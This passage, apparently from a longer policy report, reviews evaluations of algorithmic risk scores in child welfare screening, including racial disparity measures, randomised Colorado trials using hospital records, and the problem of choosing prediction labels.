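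That decline seems too large for screening alone to explain. The share of Black referrals that staff screened in fell by about 4 points over the whole study period. About 9% of investigated GPS referrals led to a removal within three months, so 4 fewer investigations per 100 referrals would normally prevent about 0.4 removals, not 1.4. The tool may have changed which families staff investigated more than the totals show, or investigators may have started handling neglect cases differently for some other reason, which a comparison with abuse cases would not detect.

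Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied less among screeners after the tool was introduced. They included 29 screeners, some with as few as 20 referrals in a period, and chance alone can produce a wide gap in so few cases. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had limited a similar analysis to 11 screeners with at least 350 referrals in each period. They found no significant change in consistency, though they probably had too few screeners to detect one.

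### The second evaluation

In March 2023, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a second evaluation by the same Stanford researchers. It compares referrals from before any tool was in use, again January 2015 to July 2016, with referrals from late October 2019 to early October 2020. The three-year gap makes this comparison weaker than the one in the first evaluation, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the later period.

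The default rules changed decisions. Before the tool, staff screened in 51% of children who met the criteria for the High-Risk Protocol, only slightly more than the 47% for children with medium scores. In the later period, they screened in 82% of the high-risk group. For children who met the criteria for the Low-Risk Protocol, the rate fell from 31% to 19%.

It is much less clear that the tool changed removals or case openings. After adjustment, removals within six months of an investigation fell by 33% for both GPS and CPS investigations, although the county did not use the score for CPS. The share of investigations in which the county opened a case fell by 20% for GPS referrals and 18% for CPS referrals. One likely reason is that in March 2019 the county stopped automatically opening a case when an investigation reached its sixtieth day.

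GPS referrals became slightly less likely to be followed by another referral within six months, by 1.2 percentage points after an investigation and 1.4 after a closure, while CPS cases showed no significant fall. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services report describes the overall improvement as modest and does not separate the tool's effect from that of the new rules around it.

### What a narrower gap can show

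The studies give very different pictures of the racial gap in screening.

| Study and method | Later period | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, unadjusted | December 2016–May 2018 | 9.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, unadjusted | August 2016–September 2019 | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, at equal scores | August 2016–September 2019 | 6.4 points | 3.3 points |
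| Allegheny County Department of Human Services, adjusted | October 2019–October 2020 | 5.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services, unadjusted | October 2019–October 2020 | 6.7 points | 13.5 points |

In the second evaluation, the adjusted gap narrowed but the unadjusted gap doubled. The adjusted figures compare children with similar ages, histories and score categories. An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose the tool flags 40% of Black children and 20% of white children. Before the tool is introduced, staff investigate 55% of the Black children it would have flagged and 50% of the other Black children. For white children, the figures are 50% and 45%. Overall, staff investigate 52% of Black children and 46% of white children, a gap of 6 percentage points.

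After the tool arrives, staff investigate 80% of flagged children and 35% of the rest, regardless of race. The racial gap within each category has fallen from 5 points to zero. But staff now investigate 53% of all Black children and 44% of all white children, so the overall gap has grown to 9 points. Adjusting for the score hides this increase because the score caused it.

The real increase may have a cause other than the score. The county used to close most new referrals about families who already had an open case, but by July 2019 it was investigating most of them. If more Black families had open cases, this change would have widened the gap even if the score had no effect. The adjusted analysis accounts for both open cases and scores, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Rittenhouse and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding families with open cases, but their data end just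 before the second evaluation's later period begins.

The gap at equal scores is the right measure only if the score reflects danger equally well for both groups. In that case, the county should want staff to treat equal scores alike, even if the overall gap grows. If the score overstates the danger to Black children, treating equal scores alike means investigating Black families more often than white families whose children face the same danger. If it understates the danger, the same policy leaves more Black children unprotected. The 48% reduction therefore shows that staff became more consistent with the score, but it doesn't show that they became fairer.

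The unadjusted reduction of 31% avoids this problem and is useful evidence against the claim that the early versions widened the gap in practice. It does not show that the scores were unbiased, because even a skewed score can narrow the gap if earlier decisions were more skewed. It also does not show which children benefited, because staff may have spared Black families needless investigations or missed more Black children in danger. According to both county evaluations, nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment in each group.

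### A county that could show the score only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced its tool in December 2021. (Vaithianathan also led the development of Allegheny's tool.) The county's tool predicts removal within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. It uses nothing from the current referral and sets no default. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss up to four referrals in an hour. Because of a technical limit, morning teams could see the score but afternoon teams could not.

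If referrals were assigned to teams purely at random, the afternoon decisions would show what the morning teams would have done without the score. The average score was 11 in both sessions, but the mix of callers and allegations differed somewhat. The researchers therefore needed to know whether morning and afternoon teams had made different decisions before the tool was introduced.

The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design with about 130,000 observations. But according to the paper's discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps ruled out that design by making it impossible to tell morning sessions from afternoon ones throughout the study. The main estimates of the tool's effect use only 6,845 observations.

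Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced investigations of lower-risk referrals and moved some of these families to a less intrusive assessment. In their most fully adjusted model, referrals in the "low" and "medium" categories were about 9 points less likely to lead to an investigation when a team used the score. A second analysis, with 22,792 observations, compared referrals by whether the score was available, regardless of whether anybody used it. In that analysis, investigations fell by only 2 to 4 points in the three lower categories and rose by about 5 points in the "high" category.

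The unadjusted figures show the opposite pattern, with morning teams screening in 48% of children after the tool arrived and afternoon teams 37%. If morning teams had always investigated more, the score could still have reduced their rate, but this can't be checked because the timestamps are missing. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than the term "natural experiment" suggests.

The effects also weakened over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Staff may have learned to anticipate the score, or looked at it out of routine and then ignored it. How the score was displayed may have mattered more than the score itself. Teams were more likely to investigate when a referral's predicted risk was just high enough to turn the label from orange to red than when it fell just short. Most other color changes had no detectable effect.

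### Tools used during investigations

The tools discussed so far help staff decide whether to investigate. Others score children during an investigation, and can affect whether the investigator confirms maltreatment and what the agency does next. Baron and colleagues attributed most of Michigan's unwarranted disparity in placements to investigators, so a tool used at this stage could do more good or more harm than one used at the hotline.

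Screening tools need a different evaluation from tools that agencies use only during investigations. A screening tool changes which children an agency investigates, so any comparison of investigated children before and after the agency adopts it involves different kinds of families. The latter tools should not cause this problem.

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, examined algorithmic risk scoring in 121 counties across eight states. The study used more than a million investigations, matching similar ones from before and after each county adopted a tool. Adoption reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1% overall. Confirmed findings fell among Black and Hispanic children, did not change significantly among white children, and rose among high-risk children and those from poor families. The effects varied between counties.

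A narrower racial gap can coincide with closer scrutiny of poor families. Eiermann notes that reliance on public assistance was particularly common among the families of high-risk children. These children may have faced more danger, or the records may have contained more about them.

The tools did not reduce later confirmed findings, although preventing repeat maltreatment is one of their stated aims. The most common tool was Rapid Safety Feedback, which Illinois abandoned in 2017. Eiermann describes the outcome it predicted as another finding of maltreatment within 12 months, whereas press reports said it predicted serious injury or death. A prediction above 50% usually leads to a closer review of the case and a second look by a supervisor.

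Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process*, studied Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which combines a risk-scoring model with quality reviews and staff coaching. Results differed between counties in the same state. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, poorer families were investigated more in some counties, while disparities fell in others. Coaching could produce either result without the score, so the study measures the effect of the whole program, not of the model alone.

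### Judging a model by its own label

Most of these studies evaluate decisions by what the agency did later. When a study uses placement as its outcome and the model also predicts placement, the evaluation repeats the model's errors.

The invented groups A and B each have 1,000 children, of whom 100 suffer serious harm. In group A, 68 children enter placement, including 18 who suffer no harm. In group B, 124 children do, including 54 who suffer no harm. One hypothetical agency investigates exactly the 200 harmed children, and another investigates exactly the 192 who will enter placement. Which agency investigates does not affect who enters placement.

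The first agency found every harmed child, while the second missed 80 harmed children and investigated 72 who suffered no harm. But an evaluator who judged decisions by placement would find no mistakes at the second agency and would count 80 needless investigations and 72 missed children at the first.

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the Allegheny tool improved welfare for both Black and white children. Their argument relies on counting a closed referral as a false negative if a child enters placement within six months, and an investigated referral as a false positive if no child does.

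| Share of all GPS referrals | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, Black | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| False negatives, white | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| False positives, Black | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positives, white | 37.0% | 35.6% |

These figures suggest that staff became slightly better at choosing referrals that would lead to placement. But if an investigator got the heat turned back on for the two brothers in the earlier example and they stayed at home, their referral would count as a false positive. The researchers acknowledge that an investigation can help without a placement and may even prevent one.

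They also estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, and found that it fell from about 9–10 points to 6–7. This is closer to the right question than comparing children with equal scores, but they again used placement within six months to represent maltreatment, partly because the score does not directly influence removals. Their results were similar when they used later investigations, which the score can influence.

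The score can still affect placements indirectly. Suppose that each year staff close referrals about 100 children in danger, and that somebody calls again about 60 of them. Before the tool, staff investigate 30 of the 60, and 15 enter placement. With the tool, the same families get low scores again, so staff investigate only 20, and 10 enter placement. The measured number of false negatives falls by a third, although staff missed just as many children the first time and found fewer the second. (These numbers are invented.)

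This probably does not explain the fall in false negatives that Rittenhouse and colleagues found, because the fall occurred among high-scoring referrals, which staff had begun to investigate more often. The rate hardly changed among low- and medium-scoring referrals. The problem is more serious for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services evaluation, which treats a fall in later investigations as a sign of safety for children whose referrals staff had closed. By then, staff were using the tool to help decide whether to open those later investigations.

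Placement is also an ambiguous measure of success. The county's second evaluation treats fewer removals after an investigation as evidence of greater safety. Haim and Vaithianathan found slightly more removals when teams used the score, and suggest this may reflect better targeting of serious cases. Because either interpretation could be right, removals alone cannot show whether children are safer.

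## Randomised trials in two Colorado counties

In a randomized trial, chance decides which families' scores a team can see. The two groups of families should then be alike on average, including in how much danger their children face, so a later difference between them probably comes from the tool. Two Colorado counties have run such trials. The larger trial also followed the children through hospital records, so its evaluation of the tool didn't have to rely on the agency's own decisions.

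### How the larger trial worked

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) evaluated a tool in an unnamed county, one of Colorado's largest. The tool came from Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which also built several of the tools described earlier. Some of the paper's estimates are smaller in its February 2026 revision.

The tool predicts placement within two years and gives each child a score from 1 to 20. The chance of placement is less than 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a score of 15, and 48% for a score of 20. The developers fitted the model to about 500,000 child-referrals from across the state, and its AUC is 76%. The model relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and uses nothing from the current allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of this information.

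Teams of about six people met each weekday morning to discuss new referrals. They read the allegation aloud, then checked the tool. It showed every child's score and emphasized the highest for families in the score group, but showed no score for families in the control group. The county encouraged but did not require teams to look at the score, and a score did not automatically trigger an investigation.

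The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020, and the analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. The software assigned each household, identified by the mother, to a group the first time it appeared, and the household stayed in that group for any later referral. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Grimon and Mills compared the full groups, whether or not teams had looked at the score, so their main estimates measure the effect of offering teams the score.

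### Why hospital records make a stronger test

The agency's own records would have been a poor test because a tool can change them without making any child safer. A hospital, by contrast, records a broken arm whether or not the county investigated the family.

Hospital visits are still a proxy, and they miss much neglect. But in a randomized trial, injuries that never reach a hospital are equally likely to go uncounted in either group. The missing cases can make an effect look smaller than it is, but they are unlikely to produce a false one.

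Grimon and Mills matched the children to hospital and emergency room records from the whole state, so they could still count visits by families who moved within Colorado. They left out the first 30 days after the referral, when an investigator might send a child to a doctor about an old, untreated problem. They then combined six kinds of visit into a harm index:

1. Count each child's visits of each kind.
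2. Convert each count into standard deviations from the control group's average. (A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread.)
3. Average the six results, and rescale them so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The index gives rare kinds of visit as much weight as common ones. A child with one injury scores close to average, while a child with repeated visits of several kinds scores far above it. One visit can count more than once, for instance if a child has an injury and has also been exposed to drugs.

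### What happened to the children

The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group (p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered placement during the trial than for other children.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 control children | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
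| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the declines was statistically significant alone. Because the categories overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent declines would be. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, which suggests that families in the score group had not simply become less willing to seek care.

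The agency's records alone show no clear effect of the tool. In the control group, 61% of children had a re-referral and 3.5% entered placement. In the group with scores, the re-referral rate was 1.8 percentage points lower and the placement rate 0.3 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

Grimon and Mills suggest that re-referrals are a noisy measure because they depend on who calls. Re-referrals from police fell by 12.5% and those from school staff and other educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. A skeptic could also doubt the hospital result because re-referrals showed no overall change.

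### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated about 30% of the children in both groups. More surprisingly, the investigation rate at each score was almost the same with or without the tool, even for high-scoring children.

The score did contain useful information, since high-scoring children in the control group later had more harm-related hospital visits. But it was only part of what teams had to consider. State law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and bars them from investigating a complaint that does not amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score. The county had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

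The tool could still help if it changed which children teams chose to investigate at each score. Neither the investigation rate nor the override rate would reveal this change, because both are the same whether a team picks children in danger or safe children with equal scores.

Two of the researchers' tests suggest that teams with the score made better choices about which children to screen in. If they did, the children they screened out should have been safer. Among children whose first referral was screened out, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group, though this result was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children screened in with scores, compared with 6% of those screened in without them. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not make them search harder.

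Better choices about whom to investigate could explain the whole result only if they prevented a lot of harm. Teams investigated only 30% of children at the first referral, so to produce a fall of 0.05 standard deviations across all children, the average investigation would have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than it did in the control group. That is over a third of the gap between children who entered placement and those who did not. However, later investigations of the same children may have contributed, and the true overall effect may be smaller than 0.05.

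Grimon and Mills think the score summarized the family's history and let teams focus more on the new allegation. They searched the teams' notes for signs of this. When teams had scores, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, up from 59%, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, up from 65%. The second result is ambiguous because the word list includes "past," "prior" and "history" as well as "new" and "now," so teams may have talked more about the family's history rather than less.

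The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty or that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. This fits the idea that the score saved effort where the records were hardest to understand. Grimon and Mills also suggest that teams may have sent investigators where a visit would help most, which is not always where the risk is highest. They did not measure how much each kind of family gained from a visit, so this remains a hypothesis.

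Seeing any number may also have prompted teams to take a second look at the family. The original plan would have helped to test this. The researchers had intended to show some teams an explanation of the risk factors without a score, and others both, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2022), the American Economic Association's public record of trials. They dropped these groups because the partner organization considered them impractical. The trial therefore did not test whether a plain summary of the family's history would have worked as well as a prediction of placement. It also did not compare placement with any other label.

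### Teams with scores against the score alone

The trial had no group in which the score made the decisions, because state law would not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead made two algorithm-only comparisons.

In the first, they ranked the control children by score and assumed the county would investigate the top 30%. They then estimated what would have happened to each child, based on what the team had actually decided.

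| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the recorded outcome | Assume that closing the referral would have done no harm |
| Team closed | Subtract an assumed benefit from an investigation | Use the recorded outcome |

Nobody knows the benefit in the lower left cell, so the researchers tried a range of values, each time using the same value for every child. The assumption in the upper right cell favors the algorithm, because some of those children presumably needed the investigation they got. Together, these assumptions guarantee that the score alone will look at least as good as teams without scores, so the exercise cannot be used to compare the two.

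The trial can compare the score alone with teams that had scores. Those teams did better than this best case for the algorithm unless an investigation lowered a child's harm index by more than one standard deviation, which is unlikely. With larger reductions, the two were about equal. The difference was not statistically significant for any realistic reduction, so the trial gives only suggestive evidence that teams with scores outperformed the score alone. It is still a better test than the Allegheny comparison that judged decisions by re-referral and placement, because the trial uses hospital records.

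In the second comparison, Grimon and Mills examined whether the county should have required teams to investigate the highest-scoring children, much as Allegheny does by default. They looked at children who scored 20 but whose referrals the teams had closed. These children's harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control average when teams lacked the tool, and about 0.1 above it when teams had the tool. Teams that could see the score were apparently finding most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, so requiring investigations would have caught few others.

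That conclusion assumes that a closed referral with little later harm did not need an investigation. It also depends on a small group of children, and the fall in harm at a score of 20 was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The conclusion may not apply to a county where staff have less time to discuss each referral.

### Racial gaps in a small sample

Only 170 of the children, or 3.6%, were recorded as Black, and the county had no record of race for 29%. In the control group, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Most of the change when teams had scores came from children in the lower half of the risk range.

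| Gap in investigation rates, Black children minus others | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring children | 43 points | 2 points |
| Higher-scoring children | 11 points | 11 points |

These figures follow from the main regression. The paper's text gives the first gap as 60 points, which does not match them. Some groups underlying the table contain as few as 23 Black children, so a few families could change the figures considerably.

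The result also depends on the method of analysis. The researchers had planned to use the full 1-to-20 score instead of dividing children into two halves, and that analysis found a smaller reduction that was not statistically significant. So did an analysis that added race data from hospitals. Across all scores, the gap fell by 13 points, but this too could be due to chance.

A narrower gap among low-scoring children is an improvement only if their low scores are accurate. Dinh's study of newborns suggested that a low risk of placement can understate the danger to Black children. If the Colorado score has the same fault, teams might have avoided some investigations that were needed. Grimon and Mills found no significant increase in harm among low-scoring Black children, but they studied too few of these children to rule one out.

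They also estimated that scores narrowed gaps in the harm index by 55% to 82% between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and better-off children, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. In the algorithm-only comparison, using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without scores investigated.

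### How firm the main result is

The 95% confidence interval for the harm index runs from a reduction of about 0.10 standard deviations to almost zero. Other ways of combining the hospital visits give similar estimates, but their p-values range from 0.045 to 0.10, so small changes in method can move the result across the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The highest p-value comes from counting each visit only once, which gives a fall of 13%.

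Grimon and Mills registered the trial in August 2020, before it began. They listed the detailed hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. So they could not have chosen which kinds of hospital visit to count by looking at the results, but they had not specified in advance the index that combines them.

Some of the most striking figures come from analyses the researchers had not planned. In one, 60% fewer children were in the worst 1% of the harm index when scores were available (p = 0.004), but that group contains only about 47 children. The researchers relied on this result to estimate that the tool more than paid for itself, counting the reduction as about 20 fewer maltreated children.

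The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, also supplied the scores and ran the random assignment. Coding errors affected some assignments. The researchers removed 238 children whose original group had been overwritten. An attempted fix then assigned some siblings separately and put all of them in the score group if any of them was assigned to it. For a group of three siblings with no mother listed, the chance of being in the control group fell from one in two to one in eight. The researchers adjusted for this in their analysis. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the score group during the trial. If none of the 80 had had any harmful visits, the effect on the index would be 0.041 and no longer significant (p = 0.10).

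These errors look accidental, and the two groups had similar histories before the trial. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, although the trial was part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The registration listed an investigator from Auckland University of Technology, where the center is based, until the 2022 update removed that entry. The strongest safeguard is that the hospital data came from the Colorado Hospital Association, not the developers or the county.

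Grimon and Mills have also changed their interpretation. In the January 2025 version, they reported that injuries fell by 29% and the index by 0.06, and wrote that the tool had halved disparities in harm. In the revised paper, they report falls of 21% and 0.05 for the full sample. They still report a fall of 0.06 for children referred in the first year, whom they could follow for longer, but they had not planned that analysis. They also found that a software error had made the combined evidence on disparities look highly significant in earlier versions.

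An earlier draft suggested that teams with the tool had shifted investigations slightly away from high-scoring children. That pattern came from including 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow team that never used the tool. Without those children, there is no sign of a shift in either direction.

### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County began a year-long trial of its own tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The center also developed this tool, but Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who had no part in building it, evaluated the trial and published their results in 2025. The transcripts discussed earlier, in which caseworkers explained away most of the scores that surprised them, come from this trial.

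The county randomly decided which teams could see scores on which days. According to a summary by Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three evaluators, teams that could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but treated low-risk referrals much as before. One possible reason is that caseworkers worried more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. The evidence is only suggestive, and a change in screening does not show whether children became safer.

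COVID-19 interrupted the trial, which left it with fewer referrals. The assignment by team and day reduced its statistical power further. Referrals discussed in the same meeting share the same caseworkers, so each one adds less information than a referral assigned separately. If *m* is the number of referrals in a meeting and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, the effective sample is the actual number of referrals divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five referrals in each meeting and a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 referrals would provide about as much information as 714 independent ones. (The value of ρ is invented.)

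The design caused a different problem for longer-term comparisons. Grimon and Mills point out that a family was assigned again each time it returned to the hotline. If half of the meetings had scores, a family with one referral had a 50% chance of being discussed with a score. The chance of this happening at least once was 75% after two referrals and 88% after three.

Many families in the original control group would therefore have had scores later, which makes any lasting effect harder to detect. Comparing families that never had a score with the rest would not solve this, because the never-scored families would tend to have fewer referrals and their children may have been safer to begin with. Assigning households once, as the larger trial did, avoids the problem. But the same teams then discuss families from both groups, and what they learn from the scores could affect how they treat families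 without scores. Grimon and Mills found no evidence of this, though their estimates were imprecise.

A newer trial outside Colorado found that staff did respond to high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used scores to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later referrals for maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The fall in referrals is encouraging, but it was measured in the kind of agency records that showed no clear change in the larger Colorado trial. Some of the fall may also reflect the extra placements, since children in foster care no longer live in the homes that callers were worried about.

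## Ways to choose a better target and make human review effective

A county that wants its own model has to choose a label before it has any results to judge it by. The problems described so far suggest an order for doing this:

1. Describe the outcome of concern without mentioning the agency. "A caregiver causes serious injury or lasting deprivation" meets this standard, while "the child needs foster care" does not.
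2. For each candidate label, list the people whose decisions stand between that harm and the record.
3. For each decision, ask whether the same harm would get the same response in a different family, and whether the person deciding will have seen the model's score.
4. Compare the candidates on validity (how closely the record follows the harm), frequency, differences between groups, and timing.
5. Apply the Oracle Test. Imagine a model that predicts the chosen label perfectly, and decide whether its remaining mistakes would be tolerable.

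The second step matters because small differences at each stage multiply. In a hypothetical county, callers report 60% of harmed children, staff screen in 70% of those, the agency seeks to remove half of the children it investigates, and judges approve 90% of its requests. About 19% of harmed children then enter placement. If each rate is a tenth higher for another group (66% instead of 60%, for example), 28% of its harmed children enter placement, which is 46% more than in the first group.

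A long chain of decisions also filters out mistaken reports. If the same four rates for unharmed children are 20%, 40%, 5% and 60%, only about 2 in 1,000 unharmed children enter placement. A label based on reports alone would include 60% of harmed children but also 20% of unharmed children. Compared with reports, placement misses far more harm and can magnify differences between groups, but a recorded placement is much more likely to reflect real danger.

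### The procedure applied to four labels

| Label | Who has to act | Validity | Frequency | Differences between groups | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | A caller | Weak; includes custody disputes and repeat complaints | 53% of screened-out children in Allegheny within two years | In New York City, people report Black families at seven times the rate of white families | Can follow within weeks |
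| Substantiation | Caller, screener, investigator | Depends on local rules; means little for Allegheny's GPS referrals | 2.8% of New Zealand children by age two | Rates ranged from 16% to 54% between New Zealand offices | Follows an investigation; standards drift |
| Placement | Caller, screener, investigator, judge | Better for serious cases; misses much harm | 13% of screened-in children in Allegheny within two years | In Michigan, 13.4% of at-risk Black children and 7.6% of at-risk white children | Can take many months |
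| Hospital injury | Whoever takes the child to the hospital; a doctor, if the label is abuse | Close to physical harm; misses most neglect | Abusive injuries: 2 per 1,000 even among Allegheny's highest-scoring children | Doctors more often suspect abuse when a child is Black | Quick, but needs a link to hospital data |

Re-referral is the weakest of the four, and Allegheny's developers dropped it for similar reasons. Substantiation is easier to defend if an agency limits it to serious allegations, as New York City's child protection agency, ACS, does in its severe-harm model. That model predicts substantiated allegations of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

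For a county like Allegheny, placement is probably the most workable label to train on, mainly because the alternatives are worse. Hospital injuries are too rare to train on and leave out too much, so they are more useful for testing a model trained on another outcome.

Developers have to wait two years for a two-year label, so their newest training cases are always at least two years old. ACS retrained its severe-harm model in 2025, partly because changes in policy and practice had made current cases differ from earlier ones. Its training data now come from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. The agency has also begun to score families in CARES, a separate track for cases that do not get a standard investigation. It lists only investigations in its training data, so the selective labels problem may have returned in a new form.

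### How a better label repaired a health algorithm

The best-known example of replacing a label comes from health care. US hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for a program of extra care. It predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

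Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, an earlier version of their Allegheny study, explain why a model that correctly predicts medical spending will rank Black patients too low. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients.

Obermeyer's team trained three models on the same inputs and changed only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14% of those in the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, 21% when it predicted avoidable cost, such as the cost of emergency visits, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

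The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on data covering about 3.7 million patients. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined predicted costs with predicted health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Some of that improvement was guaranteed, because the team measured bias by counting chronic conditions and the new label included health. A count of conditions can also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. But the researchers had found the same racial gap in test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which depend less on a doctor's judgment.

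Soon after the study appeared, New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the algorithm's owner. In 2021 Obermeyer and several coauthors followed the study with the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organizations to write down the ideal target of every algorithm they use and compare it with what the algorithm predicts. This advice resembles the first two steps of the procedure above.

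Child welfare agencies cannot copy the repair, because it worked only because the data already contained a better label. Insurers hold diagnoses for most of their patients, and a laboratory measures blood sugar the same way for every patient. Nobody routinely measures neglect in every child, and deaths and injuries treated in hospital are too rare to substitute for such a measure.

An agency could create a small set of better labels by paying independent professionals to assess a random sample of referred families, including some that it screened out. The assessments would be expensive and intrusive, and parents could refuse them or conceal problems. If 10% of the children were in serious danger, the assessors would have to visit 1,000 homes to find about 100 of them. A hundred cases are too few to train a model with hundreds of variables, but they might be enough to estimate how often the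 usual label is wrong.

### Technical remedies when no better label exists

Developers can predict several events separately, as Oregon did with removals and new investigations. Each score then has a clear meaning, but the worker has to decide how to weigh them. A composite label, which counts a child as positive if any of several events occurs, avoids that decision, but most of its positive cases tend to come from the most common event. If 120 of 1,000 children enter placement and 3 others have an abusive injury on record, 98% of the positive cases are placements, so adding the injuries hardly changes what the model learns.

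Developers could give injuries more weight, but someone would have to decide how many placements should count as much as one injury, and a few children would then have a large influence on the model. Agencies have tried combining predictions and combining outcomes into a single label, with mixed results. Version 1 of Allegheny's tool merged two predictions into one number that workers could not interpret, and the Danish tool's composite label may have counted youth club places as maltreatment.

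**Correcting for known error rates.** Guerdan and colleagues start from the formula given earlier, in which α is the chance that an unharmed child gets the label and β is the chance that a harmed child does not. If developers know both rates, they can reverse the formula:

P(H=1) = (P(Y=1) − α) / (1 − α − β)

In the invented groups A and B, placement rates of 6.8% and 12.4% both convert back to the true harm rate of 10%. But the result is sensitive to errors in α, which is truly 6% in group B. If the developers believed it was 2%, they would estimate group B's harm rate at 15.3%, and if they believed it was 9%, they would estimate 5.6%. An error of three or four percentage points could therefore make two groups in equal danger appear to have very different harm rates.

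Guerdan's team also proposes a way to estimate the error rates. If developers could identify a type of family in which no child ever comes to harm, every placement from those families would be a mistake, and their placement rate would equal α. Among families in which harm is certain, the share whose children were not placed would equal β. The method assumes that such families exist and that the error rates are the same for everyone else in the group, and neither assumption is safe in child welfare. The team tested its methods on simulated outcomes and on data from health and employment trials, not on child welfare records.

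**Learning from consistent experts.** De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose using past workers' decisions as part of the label in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts what workers decided in past cases.
2. Where the prediction is confident, check whether it rests on the decisions of many workers or only a few.
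3. If many workers support it, use their shared decision as the label. Otherwise, use the recorded outcome.

Including screeners' agreement to investigate in the prediction target could help with referrals that any screener would investigate, such as an alleged assault on a baby. If the investigator makes the home safe and the baby stays there, a placement label records the case as low-risk. The screeners' agreement preserves the information that the case was serious.

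The researchers tested the method on child welfare records and found that it predicted better than a model trained on outcomes or decisions alone. But no agency appears to have used it, and its main assumption is that workers agree because they are right. Before Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, its screeners appear to have screened in Black children more readily than white children at the same risk. If most of them did this, the method would treat their agreement as expertise.

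**Predicting the benefit of a visit.** The benefit of a visit is the chance of harm if the agency closes the referral minus the chance of harm if it investigates. Coston and colleagues tested a counterfactual model on Allegheny's data that estimates a version of the first chance, but for re-referral instead of harm. Estimating the second requires data on comparable families the agency did investigate, ideally chosen at random.

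It also requires many families. If 10% of children in one type of family come to harm without a visit and 8% do with one, a trial would need about 3,300 families in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing 20 types of family separately would take about 131,000 referrals, or 11 years of Allegheny's GPS referrals at the 2017 rate. Researchers can use fewer families by assuming that similar families benefit similarly, but the estimates then depend on that assumption.

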